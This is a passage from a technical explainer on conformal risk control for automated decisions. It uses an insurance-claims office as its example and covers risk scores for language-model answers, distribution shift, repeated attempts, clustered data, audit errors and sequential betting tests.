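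For each case, they calculate how much the safest available action would lower the probability of a serious loss compared with the baseline decision. They prove that the best rule switches to the safest action where this reduction is largest and keeps the baseline decision otherwise. This rule is best because each switch reduces agreement with the baseline by the same amount.

Suppose the automated payout has a 50% chance of a serious loss on one claim and a 30% chance on another. With a human reviewer, the chances would be 45% and 2%. A score based only on the automated risk would send the first claim to review first, even though review lowers its risk by only 5 percentage points and would lower the second claim's by 28. If the average probability of a serious loss exceeds the budget β even with the safest action for every claim, no rule can meet the budget.

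In practice, the method estimates these differences from training data and uses separate past cases to choose the threshold for switching. If the fallback never causes a serious loss, the guarantee requires only exchangeability. Otherwise it requires independent cases and further conditions, and the risk can exceed the budget by order (log n)/n, where n is the number of past cases.

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays. Their baseline was a rule that Kiyani and colleagues had designed to avoid bad worst cases, with four possible decisions: no action, antibiotics, quarantine or further tests. It led to a serious loss for 18% of patients. To reduce this to 10%, the method switched 9% of patients to a fallback decision, while random switching to the same fallback had to change 22%. With a lower cutoff for a serious loss, the difference was smaller: 16% with the method and 19%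 with random switching.

Another experiment used a small language model, Qwen3-4B, as the baseline and a larger one with extended reasoning, Qwen3-32B, as the fallback. With an error budget of 30% on a set of exam questions, the method sent 48% of questions to the larger model, compared with 63% under random switching, and used 19% less computation. The larger model was wrong on 23% of questions, so the method probably could not have met a much smaller budget.

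### Scores for language models

The simplest score for a language model's answer combines the probabilities that the model assigned to the answer's *tokens* (words or parts of words), and the way they are combined can change which answer looks safer. Suppose one answer is a single token with probability 0.5, and another has five tokens with probability 0.8 each. The longer answer looks safer if the score averages over tokens, as the geometric mean in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) does. It looks riskier if the score multiplies the probabilities, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

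Another score measures *agreement*. The user asks the model the same question several times and computes the share of answers that match the most common one. Agreement requires only the text of the answers, and according to *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), it can reveal that several answers are plausible even when the token probabilities are overconfident. A model's stated confidence also requires only text. *I-CALM* (2026) uses stated confidence because the model can express it in the answer and abstain accordingly. A user can also train a *risk predictor* on past answers marked right or wrong, often with the model's internal activity as input.

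*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared risk scores on eight datasets. On TriviaQA, agreement among ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.82, while two scores based on token probabilities had about 0.61. Agreement was the best score on every dataset except one that required the model to extract data into a fixed format, where a token-based score had an AUROC of 0.82 and agreement had 0.73.

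Agreement between sampled answers doesn't reveal an error when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, studied *semantic entropy*, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. For many questions, Qwen3-4B's samples all had the same meaning. Semantic entropy therefore gave right and wrong answers to these questions the same minimal risk score, but a predictor trained on the model's internal activity gave them different scores. On TriviaQA, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy. For Llama 3.2 3B, semantic entropy was better, at 0.88 against 0.81.

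Confident errors matter most when the target is strict, as with score B. On biomedical questions answered by Ministral 8B, Phillips and colleagues found that scores based on entropy or token probability could not bring the error rate down to 15% at any useful acceptance rate. Combining these scores with the trained predictor reduced the problem. The combination also helped on most other datasets and models, but combining the predictor with semantic entropy did not reliably help on the hardest medical questions.

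A model can also check its own answer. Phalod (2026) tested this in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* by having the model choose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. The score was the probability the model gave to "true". For Qwen2.5-7B on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, replacing average token probability with this score raised the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.89 and reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.36 to 0.14. The check was much less reliable on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The small model TinyLlama had an AUROC of 0.36 there, so it tended to score wrong answers higher than correct ones. Summing the tokens' log-probabilities, without dividing by length, often worked better on TruthfulQA and did not require a second query.

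The choice of score does not always matter this much. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) tried several scores in a method that sets separate thresholds for different groups of questions. Most of the scores gave equivalent results. They consider the likelihood of the selected option a natural score for multiple-choice questions because it correlates well with accuracy and requires no extra queries.

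Kotte found little benefit from combining scores. A trained combination raised AUROC by 0.004 on average and never certified a target that no single score could. An office that wants to try several scores, or train a new one, should do so on data outside its calibration set.

### Matching the score to the loss

A good measure of uncertainty can be useless if it concerns the wrong part of the task. Jürgens and colleagues studied identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Their system predicts which substructures the molecule contains, then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match that prediction. The loss is 1 if the true molecule is not among the top candidates.

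When the goal was to rank the true molecule first, the best score measured how evenly the system spread its probability over the candidates, with a rescaled area of 0.35. Uncertainty about the substructures had an area of 0.92, and a score based on distance from the training data had 0.98, both close to random. The system can predict the substructures with little uncertainty and still rank the wrong molecule first, because several candidates may share nearly all of them. When Jürgens and colleagues measured the loss as the error in the predicted substructures, uncertainty about those substructures became the best score. Most of its advantage disappeared when they rounded each prediction to yes or no.

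The probability of the top candidate was almost as good as the best score, with an area of 0.37, and can be computed with one model instead of an ensemble of five. Training a predictor on many scores helped predict whether the true molecule was in the top 20, but not whether it ranked first.

The table shows the acceptance rates for the stronger of their two systems. They set the thresholds with Geifman and El-Yaniv's binary search, at 99.9% confidence.

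| Target error rate | True molecule in first place | In the top 5 | In the top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 7.7% | 15.5% |
| 20% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 42.5% |
| 30% | 8.7% | 28.1% | 64.9% |
| 50% | 18.3% | 55.8% | almost 100% |

The error rates on held-out spectra were all within their targets. However, the test set contained about six spectra per molecule. Errors on the same molecule are probably related, so the true confidence may be below 99.9%.

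### When no threshold can meet the budget

A low acceptance rate may be the fault of the task or the system, not the score. Let μ be the average loss if the office accepted every claim, and M the largest possible loss. Kotte shows that to keep the loss per accepted case at or below β, when μ exceeds β, the office must send at least a share

(μ − β) / (M − β)

of claims to review. If it accepts a share p, the accepted claims contribute at most pβ to the overall average loss, and the rest contribute at most (1 − p)M. These two parts must add up to at least μ, which gives the formula. For a budget per case seen, the same argument gives a minimum of (μ − β)/M.

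In the example with ten claims, μ is 0.3, so a limit of 0.1 per accepted claim means reviewing at least 22% of them, which rounds up to three. A perfect score would achieve this, while score A requires reviewing five. In the molecule study, the true molecule ranked first for 17% of spectra. At a target error rate of 20%, a perfect score could accept at most 22% of spectra, and the system accepted 5%. When the true molecule only had to be in the top 20, the maximum was 71% and the system accepted 42%. A better score could raise acceptance to these maximums, but exceeding them would require a better system.

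An office with an imperfect score should also look at its lowest-scored claims. If the average loss on even these claims is above β, and riskier-looking claims lose at least as much, no threshold can keep the average loss per accepted claim within that limit. More calibration data or a tighter bound will not help, so the office needs a better score, a better system or a looser limit. It should check enough of the lowest-scored claims to rule out bad luck.

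A budget per case seen is different because the office can always meet it by accepting fewer claims. But if accepting even the lowest-scored claims loses more than the default cost C, the office should review every claim.

Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of language model, dataset, score and target, using models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and loss targets from 5% to 20%. At 90% confidence, Kotte certified 51 combinations with Hoeffding's inequality, 72 with an empirical Bernstein bound and 80 with a betting bound. None of these exceeded its target on the test data. On the fixed-format extraction task, the average loss was 0.03, so the models could meet every target with all their outputs accepted. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the average loss was 0.80 and no combination was certified.

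The high average losses may not explain all the failures. Kotte used fixed-order testing, and the strictest threshold may accept as few as 20 past cases. Even if all 20 had zero loss, none of the three bounds could certify a target of 20% or lower. Kotte might have certified more combinations by starting with larger groups.

Kotte also set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another, in 16 tests with a target of 10%. The average losses on the new data were between 0.40 and 0.84, and the loss on accepted answers exceeded the target in 14 tests. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which adjusts the threshold after each observed loss, also failed in 14. But its formula, as printed, makes the rule more permissive after a large loss, when it should make it stricter. Unless the experiments used the opposite sign, they show little about whether adaptation helps.

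Kotte's alternative is a monitor that accepts answers only while accumulated evidence shows that the threshold is safe. It stayed within the target in all 16 tests, and on easier data, where the target was achievable, it accepted 65% to 97% of answers. The monitor needs the loss on every answer, including those it does not accept. Kotte proves that when the data can change in any way, a rule given losses only for accepted answers cannot guarantee the target at all times unless it accepts nothing.

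## How the guarantee fails in use, and what repairs it

A threshold can keep losses within budget on past claims but not on new ones. The proofs assume that new claims resemble the calibration claims, that each claim gets one proposal, and that audits measure losses correctly. Any of these assumptions can fail in use, sometimes with no visible change in the scores.

### When the cases change

If the mix of claims changes after the office has set its threshold, the accepted loss per case seen can rise, and how far depends on the size of the change. One measure of that size is the *total variation distance* d, the largest change in the probability of any event. If d = 0.05, an event that used to occur in 10% of claims now occurs in at most 15%.

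The loss from accepted claims, QL, lies between 0 and 1, so its average is the area under the curve P(QL > u) for u from 0 to 1. Each of these probabilities rises by at most d, and so does the area. Hence

new accepted loss per case seen ≤ β + d.

A new type of claim can use up nearly all of this allowance. If e-bike claims now make up 5% of the total, and the system gives all of them low scores and wrong payouts, the accepted loss rises from 0.02 to 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.069.

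A different bound applies if no kind of claim, defined by its features and its loss, becomes more than B times as common. Each kind contributes its frequency times its accepted loss, so no contribution grows more than B-fold, and

new accepted loss per case seen ≤ Bβ.

If floods go from 10% to 20% of claims and nothing else changes, then d = 0.1 and B = 2. With β = 0.02, the first bound is 0.12 and the second is 0.04. For the e-bikes, only the first bound helps, because B is infinite when a new kind of claim appears.

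The loss per accepted case can rise further because the acceptance rate may fall at the same time. If the acceptance rate falls from p to p′, the second bound becomes Bβp/p′, where β is now the limit on the loss per accepted case. If B = 2 and the acceptance rate halves, the loss per accepted case could be four times its limit.

The office can look for a change by training a classifier to tell recent claims from calibration claims. On an equal mix of the two, no classifier can be right more than (1 + d)/2 of the time, so if one is right 55% of the time on claims it did not train on, d is probably at least 0.1. This check needs no new audits, but it can only detect changes in the features the classifier uses.

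An office that expects a limited change can allow for it by running the threshold rule with a budget of β/B or β − d. For the floods, the budget would be 0.01 instead of 0.02.

### Reweighting past cases

If the office knows how the mix has changed, it can do better by counting each past claim in proportion to how much more common its kind has become. In the flood example, past flood claims get a weight of 2 and all others a weight of 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. The threshold rule then accepts a new claim of weight w if

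(w + weighted loss of past claims that score no higher) / (w + sum of past weights) ≤ β.

In the original proof, each of the 1,000 claims was equally likely to be the new one. With reweighting, each claim's chance is proportional to its weight, and the same argument works with weighted sums. Bai and Jin prove that SCoRE keeps both guarantees when the weights are exactly right.

Claims of a kind that was once rare but has become common get large weights, which make them hard to accept. With 999 past claims whose weights average 1 and a budget of 0.02, the rule cannot accept a new claim with a weight above about 20, even if no past claim had any loss. Aldirawi and colleagues find the same problem in their bounds, whose error grows with the largest weight. Capping the weights reduces variability but introduces bias.

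Offices usually have to estimate the weights, for example from a classifier's odds that a claim is recent. The guarantee then holds only in the limit of large samples, if the estimates approach the true weights. Bai and Jin also describe a version with adjusted weights that requires only that either the weights or a model of the expected loss be right in the limit.

A drug-discovery experiment tested estimated weights on 906 molecules, with 40% used to train the predictors, 30% for calibration and 30% for testing. To create a shift, each test molecule was kept with a probability that rose the further its molecular weight was from 400. A classifier trained on a separate shifted sample estimated the weights. Over 100 runs, both the accepted loss per molecule seen and the batch average stayed within their targets.

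However, the shift was mild. The probability of keeping a molecule was always between 0.5 and 1, so no kind of molecule could become twice as common. For molecular weights between 100 and 700, B was at most about 1.4. Even without reweighting, the accepted loss per molecule seen would have been at most Bβ.

The simulations used three increasingly complex shifts. In the last, some cases were up to six times as likely to be kept as others. With 1,000 calibration cases and estimated weights, both kinds of loss again stayed close to or below their targets.

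An office may also need to accept a minimum share of the new cases, which is much harder. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study rules that must both limit the error rate among accepted cases and reach a minimum acceptance rate after a shift. They prove that if the office knows B but not the weights, no procedure can reliably certify such a rule whenever one exists, no matter how much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, their method certified a rule in 583 when it had the exact weights and in only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of the certified rules violated its guarantee. A weighted conformal method that does not guarantee both requirements failed significantly in 40 settings, and a rule that treated its estimates as exact failed in 662.

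### When the same inputs have different losses

Reweighting works only if claims with the same features still have the same expected loss. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a case where this holds, using a system that routes customer requests with a target error rate of 10%. When they raised the share of requests that matched none of the system's categories to 30%, the old threshold gave an error rate of 24.7%. Exact weights reduced the rate to 6.5%, with the system accepting 45.5% of requests.

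The next test changed the outcomes but not the distribution of inputs, so all the weights were 1 and reweighting did nothing. Recalibrating on fresh labels lowered the error rate to 8.7% but roughly halved the acceptance rate. When the shift was twice as severe, the recalibrated rule accepted nothing.

A change to the automated system can have this effect even if the claims stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for the language model Qwen3-4B on science questions, again with a target of 10%, and then changed the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning. The error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Recalibrating the threshold with the new prompt reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the acceptance rate fell from 67% to 36%. Rewording the original prompt more formally made almost no difference.

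Recalibration does not always need much data. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B from one set of exam questions to another, 25 labelled questions from the new set were too few to certify any threshold. With 50, the model could answer 28% of the new questions, and with 500 it could answer 70%.

### How often certified thresholds fail on new groups

In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured how often certified thresholds exceed their targets when the new cases come from groups absent from the calibration data. They simulated six groups with different error rates. In one set of trials, they mixed all six groups and split the cases at random. In the other, they calibrated on three groups and tested on the other three. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the exact binomial limit failed, where δ allowed a failure rate of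 10%.

| Target error rate | Random split | Unseen groups | Unseen groups, strictest group threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

Betting bounds failed in 9% to 29% of the trials with unseen groups but almost never on random splits of the same data, so the new groups must have caused the failures. Thresholds with no margin for chance failed even without a shift, in 49% to 73% of trials in a separate simulation with 200 calibration cases and a target of 5%.

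For the last column, Zhou and Wang computed a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. At a target of 10%, this reduced the acceptance rate from 62% to 2%. The strictest threshold also provides no guarantee for a new group that is harder than all the calibration groups.

On real data, nearly all the failures came from a few hard groups. In one task, a detector had to recognise images from AI generators that were absent from the calibration data. At a target of 20%, the threshold never failed when the test set included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when it included all three. In another task, detecting faulty machines by their sound, the threshold failed in 63% of trials that tested on valves and in none of the others. The target for this task was 40% because the scores were too weak to certify a stricter one.

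Language models show a similar pattern. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used them to choose among fixed options, with a risk target of 10%, and tested them on new subjects, changed frequencies of the right answer, and altered lists of options. The risk at the certified threshold exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests when the score was learned from several uncertainty signals, and in 5 to 15 when the score was the model's highest option probability. Saeed and colleagues trained the learned score and certified the thresholds partly on two other shifted datasets, but they note that no guarantee is possible for shifts that the calibration data do not cover.

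Saeed and colleagues decided against raising the score for inputs far from the training data, because some unfamiliar inputs were easy and some familiar-looking questions got confident wrong answers. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, found that using distance also reduced the share of ordinary images accepted. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, a score based on the spread of the classifier's probabilities accepted 84.8% of test images, while a score that also used distance accepted 80.6%. With 250 calibration images, the score that used distance could not certify the target.

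Every threshold that Gogulapati certified had a test error rate below its target. Despite its name, the study used only unaltered images from one standard dataset and one trained classifier, so it does not measure a failure rate under a shift. Gogulapati states that the certificates do not extend to shifted data.

### Groups hidden by the average

A bound on the overall loss can hold while one group's loss is far above the budget, even when nothing has changed. In the earlier example, 90% of accepted claims concerned cars and 10% floods, and the average loss was 0.04 overall but 0.31 on floods. In general, if β limits the average loss per accepted claim and a group makes up a share g of those claims, the group's average loss can be as high as β/g. For floods with β = 0.04, that is 0.40.

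The hidden group also makes the overall bound sensitive to the mix of accepted claims. If floods rise to 30% of accepted claims, the average loss becomes 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.10, although the system is no worse at either kind of claim. The office can detect the problem by reporting audited losses separately for each group, if it has enough audits in each.

Salem and colleagues measured this effect. They sorted science questions into easy, medium and hard groups of equal size, set one threshold for all three with a target error rate of 10%, and then raised the share of hard questions to half. The error rate exceeded the target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. When each group had its own threshold, the error rate did not exceed the target in any trial for either model.

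They had defined difficulty by the same score they used for the threshold, which could have exaggerated the effect. When they defined it by another model's scores instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% and 36% of trials, and separate thresholds failed in 2%.

Setting a separate threshold for each group leaves small groups with too little data. The hierarchical method of Salem and colleagues arranges the groups in a tree, with all questions at the top and narrower groups below. The office calibrates the narrowest groups first, then calibrates each wider group on only the past questions that its narrower groups did not accept, because these tend to be harder. A new question starts in its narrowest group and moves up to the next one if it does not pass. The method divides δ by the number of groups so that the guarantee covers all of them at once.

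The table compares this method with a single threshold over 500 random splits, without any shift.

| Model | Acceptance, single threshold | Acceptance, hierarchical | Trials over target, single threshold | Trials over target, hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |

The hierarchical method lowered the acceptance rate by 21 to 37 percentage points. For Qwen3-4B, the average error rate fell to 1.8%, so the method was much stricter than the 10% target required. The single threshold failed more often than the allowed 5%, probably because the procedure picks the best of 100 thresholds without correcting for the search, and because the test sets were small. The hierarchical method also lacks this correction, so an office that wants a strict guarantee should add one.

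Narrow groups also need many more audits. Suppose the true error rate is 5%, the target is 10%, and the office wants an 80% chance of certifying each group. Priye and colleagues calculate that one group alone needs 179 accepted past cases, while each of fifty groups needs 450, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate is 9% instead, each of the fifty needs 13,407.

Merging groups reduces these numbers, but the merged groups may not be meaningful. When Priye and colleagues allowed merges only within the same business area, the acceptance rate fell by 17 to 25 percentage points compared with unrestricted merging. Alternatively, the office can give a larger part of δ to groups close to passing, as long as it fixes the division before looking at the certification data. In simulations, a practical version of this raised the acceptance rate by about one percentage point on average.

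### Repeated attempts

When the rule rejects a payout, the automated system might revise it and submit it again. Each attempt gives a bad proposal another chance to get a low score by luck. If the accepted loss from each attempt, taken alone, averages at most β, the sum over k attempts averages at most kβ, even if the attempts are not independent. The office acts on at most one proposal, so its accepted loss also averages at most kβ per case seen. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026), which concerns robotic inspection, likewise counts every permitted attempt when only the error rate per attempt is known.

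The expected loss can come close to the bound. Suppose the system assesses half of all claims correctly and the rule accepts these at once. For the other half, every proposal is wrong with a loss of 1, and each has an independent 4% chance of passing.

| Attempts allowed | Accepted loss per case seen | Bound kβ | Loss per accepted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
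| 10 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The loss per accepted case rises because the system resubmits only the claims that it cannot assess correctly. If all claims were alike and the attempts independent, this loss would stay the same. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that the accepted proposal would then be wrong with probability b/s, where s is the chance that an attempt passes and b is the chance that it passes and is wrong. An office can check whether resubmission raises its loss by comparing audited losses for first and later attempts.

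The simplest repair is to run the threshold rule with a budget of β/k. For β = 0.02 and k = 5 attempts, this raises the minimum number of past claims from 49 to 249. The repair is valid only if the past claims also represent later attempts. Proposals that the system revises in response to a rejection may differ from first proposals, so they need their own calibration data.

To avoid dividing the budget, the office can use the same repair as for the optimizer's curse. The system always produces k proposals and submits only the one with the lowest score, and past claims go through the same selection. The ordinary threshold rule then applies with the full budget β.

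Another option is to check each proposal more than once. In the example, a wrong proposal would pass two independent checks only 0.16% of the time, and ten attempts would produce an accepted loss of about 0.008 per case seen. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) proves that repeated independent checks of the same answer improve reliability, but notes that the result does not cover drawing new answers until one passes. Repeated checks do not help if the checker misses the same mistake every time.

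### Proposals optimised to score well

A system that searches thousands of payouts for a low risk score, or learns from which ones pass, is making many attempts at once, so the optimizer's curse applies to every claim. Picking one of k independent proposals, by any method, makes no proposal more than k times as likely as before, so the bound Bβ again gives kβ. For a search over thousands of proposals, kβ is usually above 1, and the bound guarantees nothing. Training can make a previously almost impossible proposal very likely, so B may have no useful limit.

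A warning sign is that risk scores fall while audited losses stay the same or rise. The office then needs new calibration data from the optimised system, and again after each further round of optimisation.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) observed how far optimisation can move a system. They trained a small language model to propose sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins, and repeatedly retrained it towards higher-scoring sequences. Sequences that broke the task's rules counted as a loss of 1, and without any control their share quickly rose above 80%. The training rewarded only quality, so training the model to lower the risk score itself might have done even more harm.

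One remedy limits how much more likely an action can become under the new system than it was under the old, safe one. If the old system proposed £1,000 for a claim with probability 0.1 and the new one proposes it with probability 0.6, a cap of 2 reduces the new probability to 0.2. The method then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A low cap keeps the resulting system close to the old one, while a high cap leaves the new one almost unchanged.

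### Decisions that change later cases

Decisions can also affect later claims. If the office retrains its system on the claims it accepted, later proposals depend on earlier decisions. If customers learn that the system rarely questions luggage claims, more people may exaggerate them. The claims are then no longer exchangeable, because earlier outcomes influence later claims but not the reverse. One sign of this is that losses or scores change after each update of the system or the threshold.

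Conformal policy control deals with the part of this change that comes from the system itself. The office doesn't know how a payout will turn out, but it can compute how likely each version of its system was to propose it. It proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a safe system whose expected loss is at most β, and collect cases with known losses.
2. For each possible cap, reweight these cases by how likely the capped new system would be to produce them, compared with the systems that actually did.
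3. Add the worst possible loss for the next case, as in the ordinary threshold rule.
4. Raise the cap from its lowest value, and stop before the estimated loss exceeds β.

For losses between 0 and 1, Prinster and colleagues prove that the expected loss of the resulting system is at most

β + max(β, 1 − β) · ε,

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one case replaces another. With β = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. It covers the loss over all cases, since the safe system takes the place of the default action.

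The proof uses exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds, so the experiments used approximations. In three tests where a model repeatedly chose its own next training examples, the method kept losses within the target of 0.2. It also limited the share of invalid proposals in the sequence task. Moderate control slightly improved the results, probably by wasting fewer trials, but this was at targets above 0.6, far looser than most offices would accept.

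The guarantee also requires the distribution of incoming claims to stay the same. It therefore still applies if an office retrains its system, but not if customers change what they claim.

To address that problem, the office can audit a fresh random sample from each batch and use the results to set a threshold for that batch alone. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) uses this approach for electricity grids, where a fast model decides which possible equipment failures can skip a detailed check. The guarantee holds however the controller's earlier actions have changed the grid, because it relies only on the randomness of the sampling. The approach requires an audit in every period, with results available before the office has to act.

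### Clustered cases

A calibration set of 1,000 claims may contain much less information than 1,000 independent claims would. Suppose the claims come from 50 storms, 20 from each. Claims from the same storm share weather, building types and assessors, so the system may get many of them wrong for the same reason.

If the losses of two claims from the same storm have correlation ρ, the average of all the losses varies as much as an average of

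n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent claims, where n is the number of claims and m the number per storm.

| Correlation within a storm | Equivalent number of independent claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 513 |
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.5 | 95 |
| 1 | 50 |

The exact binomial limit does not account for this. For 20 errors in 1,000 accepted claims, the 95% limit was 2.9%. But if all 20 errors come from one storm, and each storm's claims are either all right or all wrong, the office has effectively seen one failure in 50 storms, so the correct limit is 9.1%.

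The office can look for clustering by counting errors per storm. If claims were independent and the error rate were 2%, fewer than 1% of storms would have three or more errors among their 20 claims.

The office can repair the guarantee by treating each storm as a single case. It averages the accepted losses within each storm and applies the threshold rule to the 50 averages. If storms are exchangeable and of equal size, this bounds the expected loss for a claim from a new storm. But 50 storms are barely enough for a budget of 0.02. The averages can add up to at most 0.02, and a single accepted error in a storm of 20 claims adds 0.05, which is over that limit. The office needs claims from more storms, since more claims from the same storms would hardly help.

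The machine-sound data in Zhou and Wang's audit are an extreme case. They contained 1,400 recordings but only seven types of machine, so they provide little evidence of how the detector would perform on an eighth type.

### Wrongly measured losses

All these methods bound the loss that the office records. If an audit records M when the true loss is L, the true accepted loss per case seen is

E[QL] = E[QM] + E[Q(L − M)].

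The guarantee limits the first term to β. The second term is the average amount by which audits understate the loss on accepted claims, and it adds directly to the bound. If auditors miss 30% of the loss, a budget of β = 0.02 allows a true loss of 0.02 / 0.7, or about 0.029. More audits of the same kind do not reduce this error.

Random mistakes in the audits usually have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of accepted assessments are wrong and auditors give the wrong verdict on a random 5% of claims. The auditors will record about 9.5% as wrong, because they mislabel far more correct assessments than incorrect ones. Salem and colleagues tested this by reversing random calibration labels for Qwen3-4B, with a target of 10% and a single threshold. Acceptance fell from 85% to 57% when they reversed 5% of labels, and to 8.5% when they reversed 10%. The true error rate fell from 7.0% to 2.8% and then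 to 0.2%.

Real audit errors may not be random. An auditor who sees the system's payout first may tend to agree with it, especially when it looks plausible. Plausible mistakes probably also get low risk scores, so the missed errors would be concentrated among the accepted claims.

To estimate how many errors the first audit misses, the office can have a second, more careful auditor, who doesn't see the system's payout, recheck a random sample of the accepted claims that the first audit passed. If the second auditor finds no errors in 200 such claims, then with 95% confidence at most 1.5% of the passed claims are wrong. An office that wants a true error rate of at most 5% among accepted claims should therefore aim for a recorded rate of 3.5%.

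## Checking accepted decisions after the rule is running

Once the office starts using its threshold, it can use new losses to check whether the guarantee still holds. But it learns only some of these losses, often months late, and it will want to repeat the check many times.

### Losses seen only for accepted decisions

If the office accepts a proposed payout, an appeal or an audit may later reveal its loss, but if it sends the claim to a reviewer, the customer never receives the proposed payout and cannot appeal against it. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) gives examples from lending and hiring, where a bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer sees how a candidate performs only after hiring them. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the main example in the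 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues on *selective labels* was bail, because a court cannot observe whether a defendant it detains would have missed the trial. Medical statisticians call a similar problem verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to a 1983 paper on diagnostic tests whose accuracy researchers had checked only in patients selected for a definitive test.

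Losses on accepted claims are enough to check the current threshold, or any lower one, because the office has accepted every claim below it. They cannot justify a higher threshold. Suppose the office accepts 40% of claims with an average loss of 0.05 and wants to accept the next 10% as well. The average loss on the added claims could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the average for the larger group could be from 0.04 to 0.24.

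*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which the data determine an exact answer. First, among cases with the same recorded features, whether the loss is observed must not depend on the loss itself. Second, every kind of case must have some chance of having its loss observed. A fixed threshold violates the second condition because losses on claims above it are never observed.

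### Auditing a random share of all claims

The office can meet both conditions by auditing a random sample that includes rejected proposals. It can audit groups at different rates if it records each claim's chance of selection and divides the audited loss by that chance. If a claim has a 5% chance of audit, its loss counts 20 times if it is selected and not at all otherwise, so on average the claim contributes its own loss.

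The table shows a month with 10,000 claims.

| Group | Claims | Chance of audit | Audited | Summed loss in audits | Estimated loss of whole group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4,000 | 5% | 200 | 10 | 200 | 0.05 |
| Just above the threshold | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 12 | 120 | 0.12 |
| Higher scores | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 20 | 2,000 | 0.40 |

If the office accepted the second group too, its loss per accepted case would be about 320/5,000 = 0.064. The group's average loss of 0.12 is below the default loss of 0.2, so accepting it would probably reduce total loss. The evidence for this is only just strong enough, because if the 12 units of loss were 12 wrong assessments, the exact 95% upper limit on the group's average loss would be about 0.19. Without the weights, the average over all 350 audits would be 0.12, about half the weighted estimate of 0.23 for all claims.

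A low chance of audit saves work but makes the estimate noisier, because one wrong assessment in the last group adds 100 units to the estimated loss. The office should therefore audit a larger share of the claims just above the threshold, where it might want to accept more.

An auditor can assess a rejected payout without anyone paying it. To learn whether rejected applicants would repay, a bank must lend to a few of them at random, and it loses money when they default. Accepted claims need random audits too, because customers who were overpaid rarely appeal.

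### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

Suppose exactly 5% of accepted assessments are wrong, which is the most the office allows. Each week the office tests a fresh sample to see whether the error rate is above 5%, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%.

Tests that each use all the data so far overlap, but their false alarms still accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary lower limit on the mean, designed to fail 10% of the time. The limit met that rate when they checked it once, but when they checked it repeatedly as the sample grew from 20 to 1,000, the share of runs with a false alarm soon exceeded 10%. Dividing the 10% among the checks kept false alarms within that rate, but gave looser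 limits than a betting method.

### A sequential betting test

The betting test starts with a stake of £1 and bets against the hypothesis that at most 5% of accepted assessments are wrong:

1. Audit accepted claims at random, one after another.
2. Multiply the money by 0.947 (exactly 18/19) for each sound assessment and by 2 for each wrong one.
3. Raise the alarm if the money reaches £20.

At an error rate of 5%, each audit multiplies the money by 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1 on average, so the bet is fair, and at a lower rate it loses money on average. The money is therefore an e-value after any number of audits.

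To see why false alarms have a probability of at most 5%, suppose the office stops betting when its total reaches £20. The expected total is still at most £1 after any number of audits, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it has reached £20 by then is at most 5%. The office can therefore check the total as often as it likes. The claims need not be independent, as long as each new one has at most a 5% chance of being wrong given all the earlier results.

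Now suppose the true error rate is 10%. The money grows by multiplication, so its logarithm changes by an average of

0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln(18/19) = 0.0693 − 0.0487 = 0.0207

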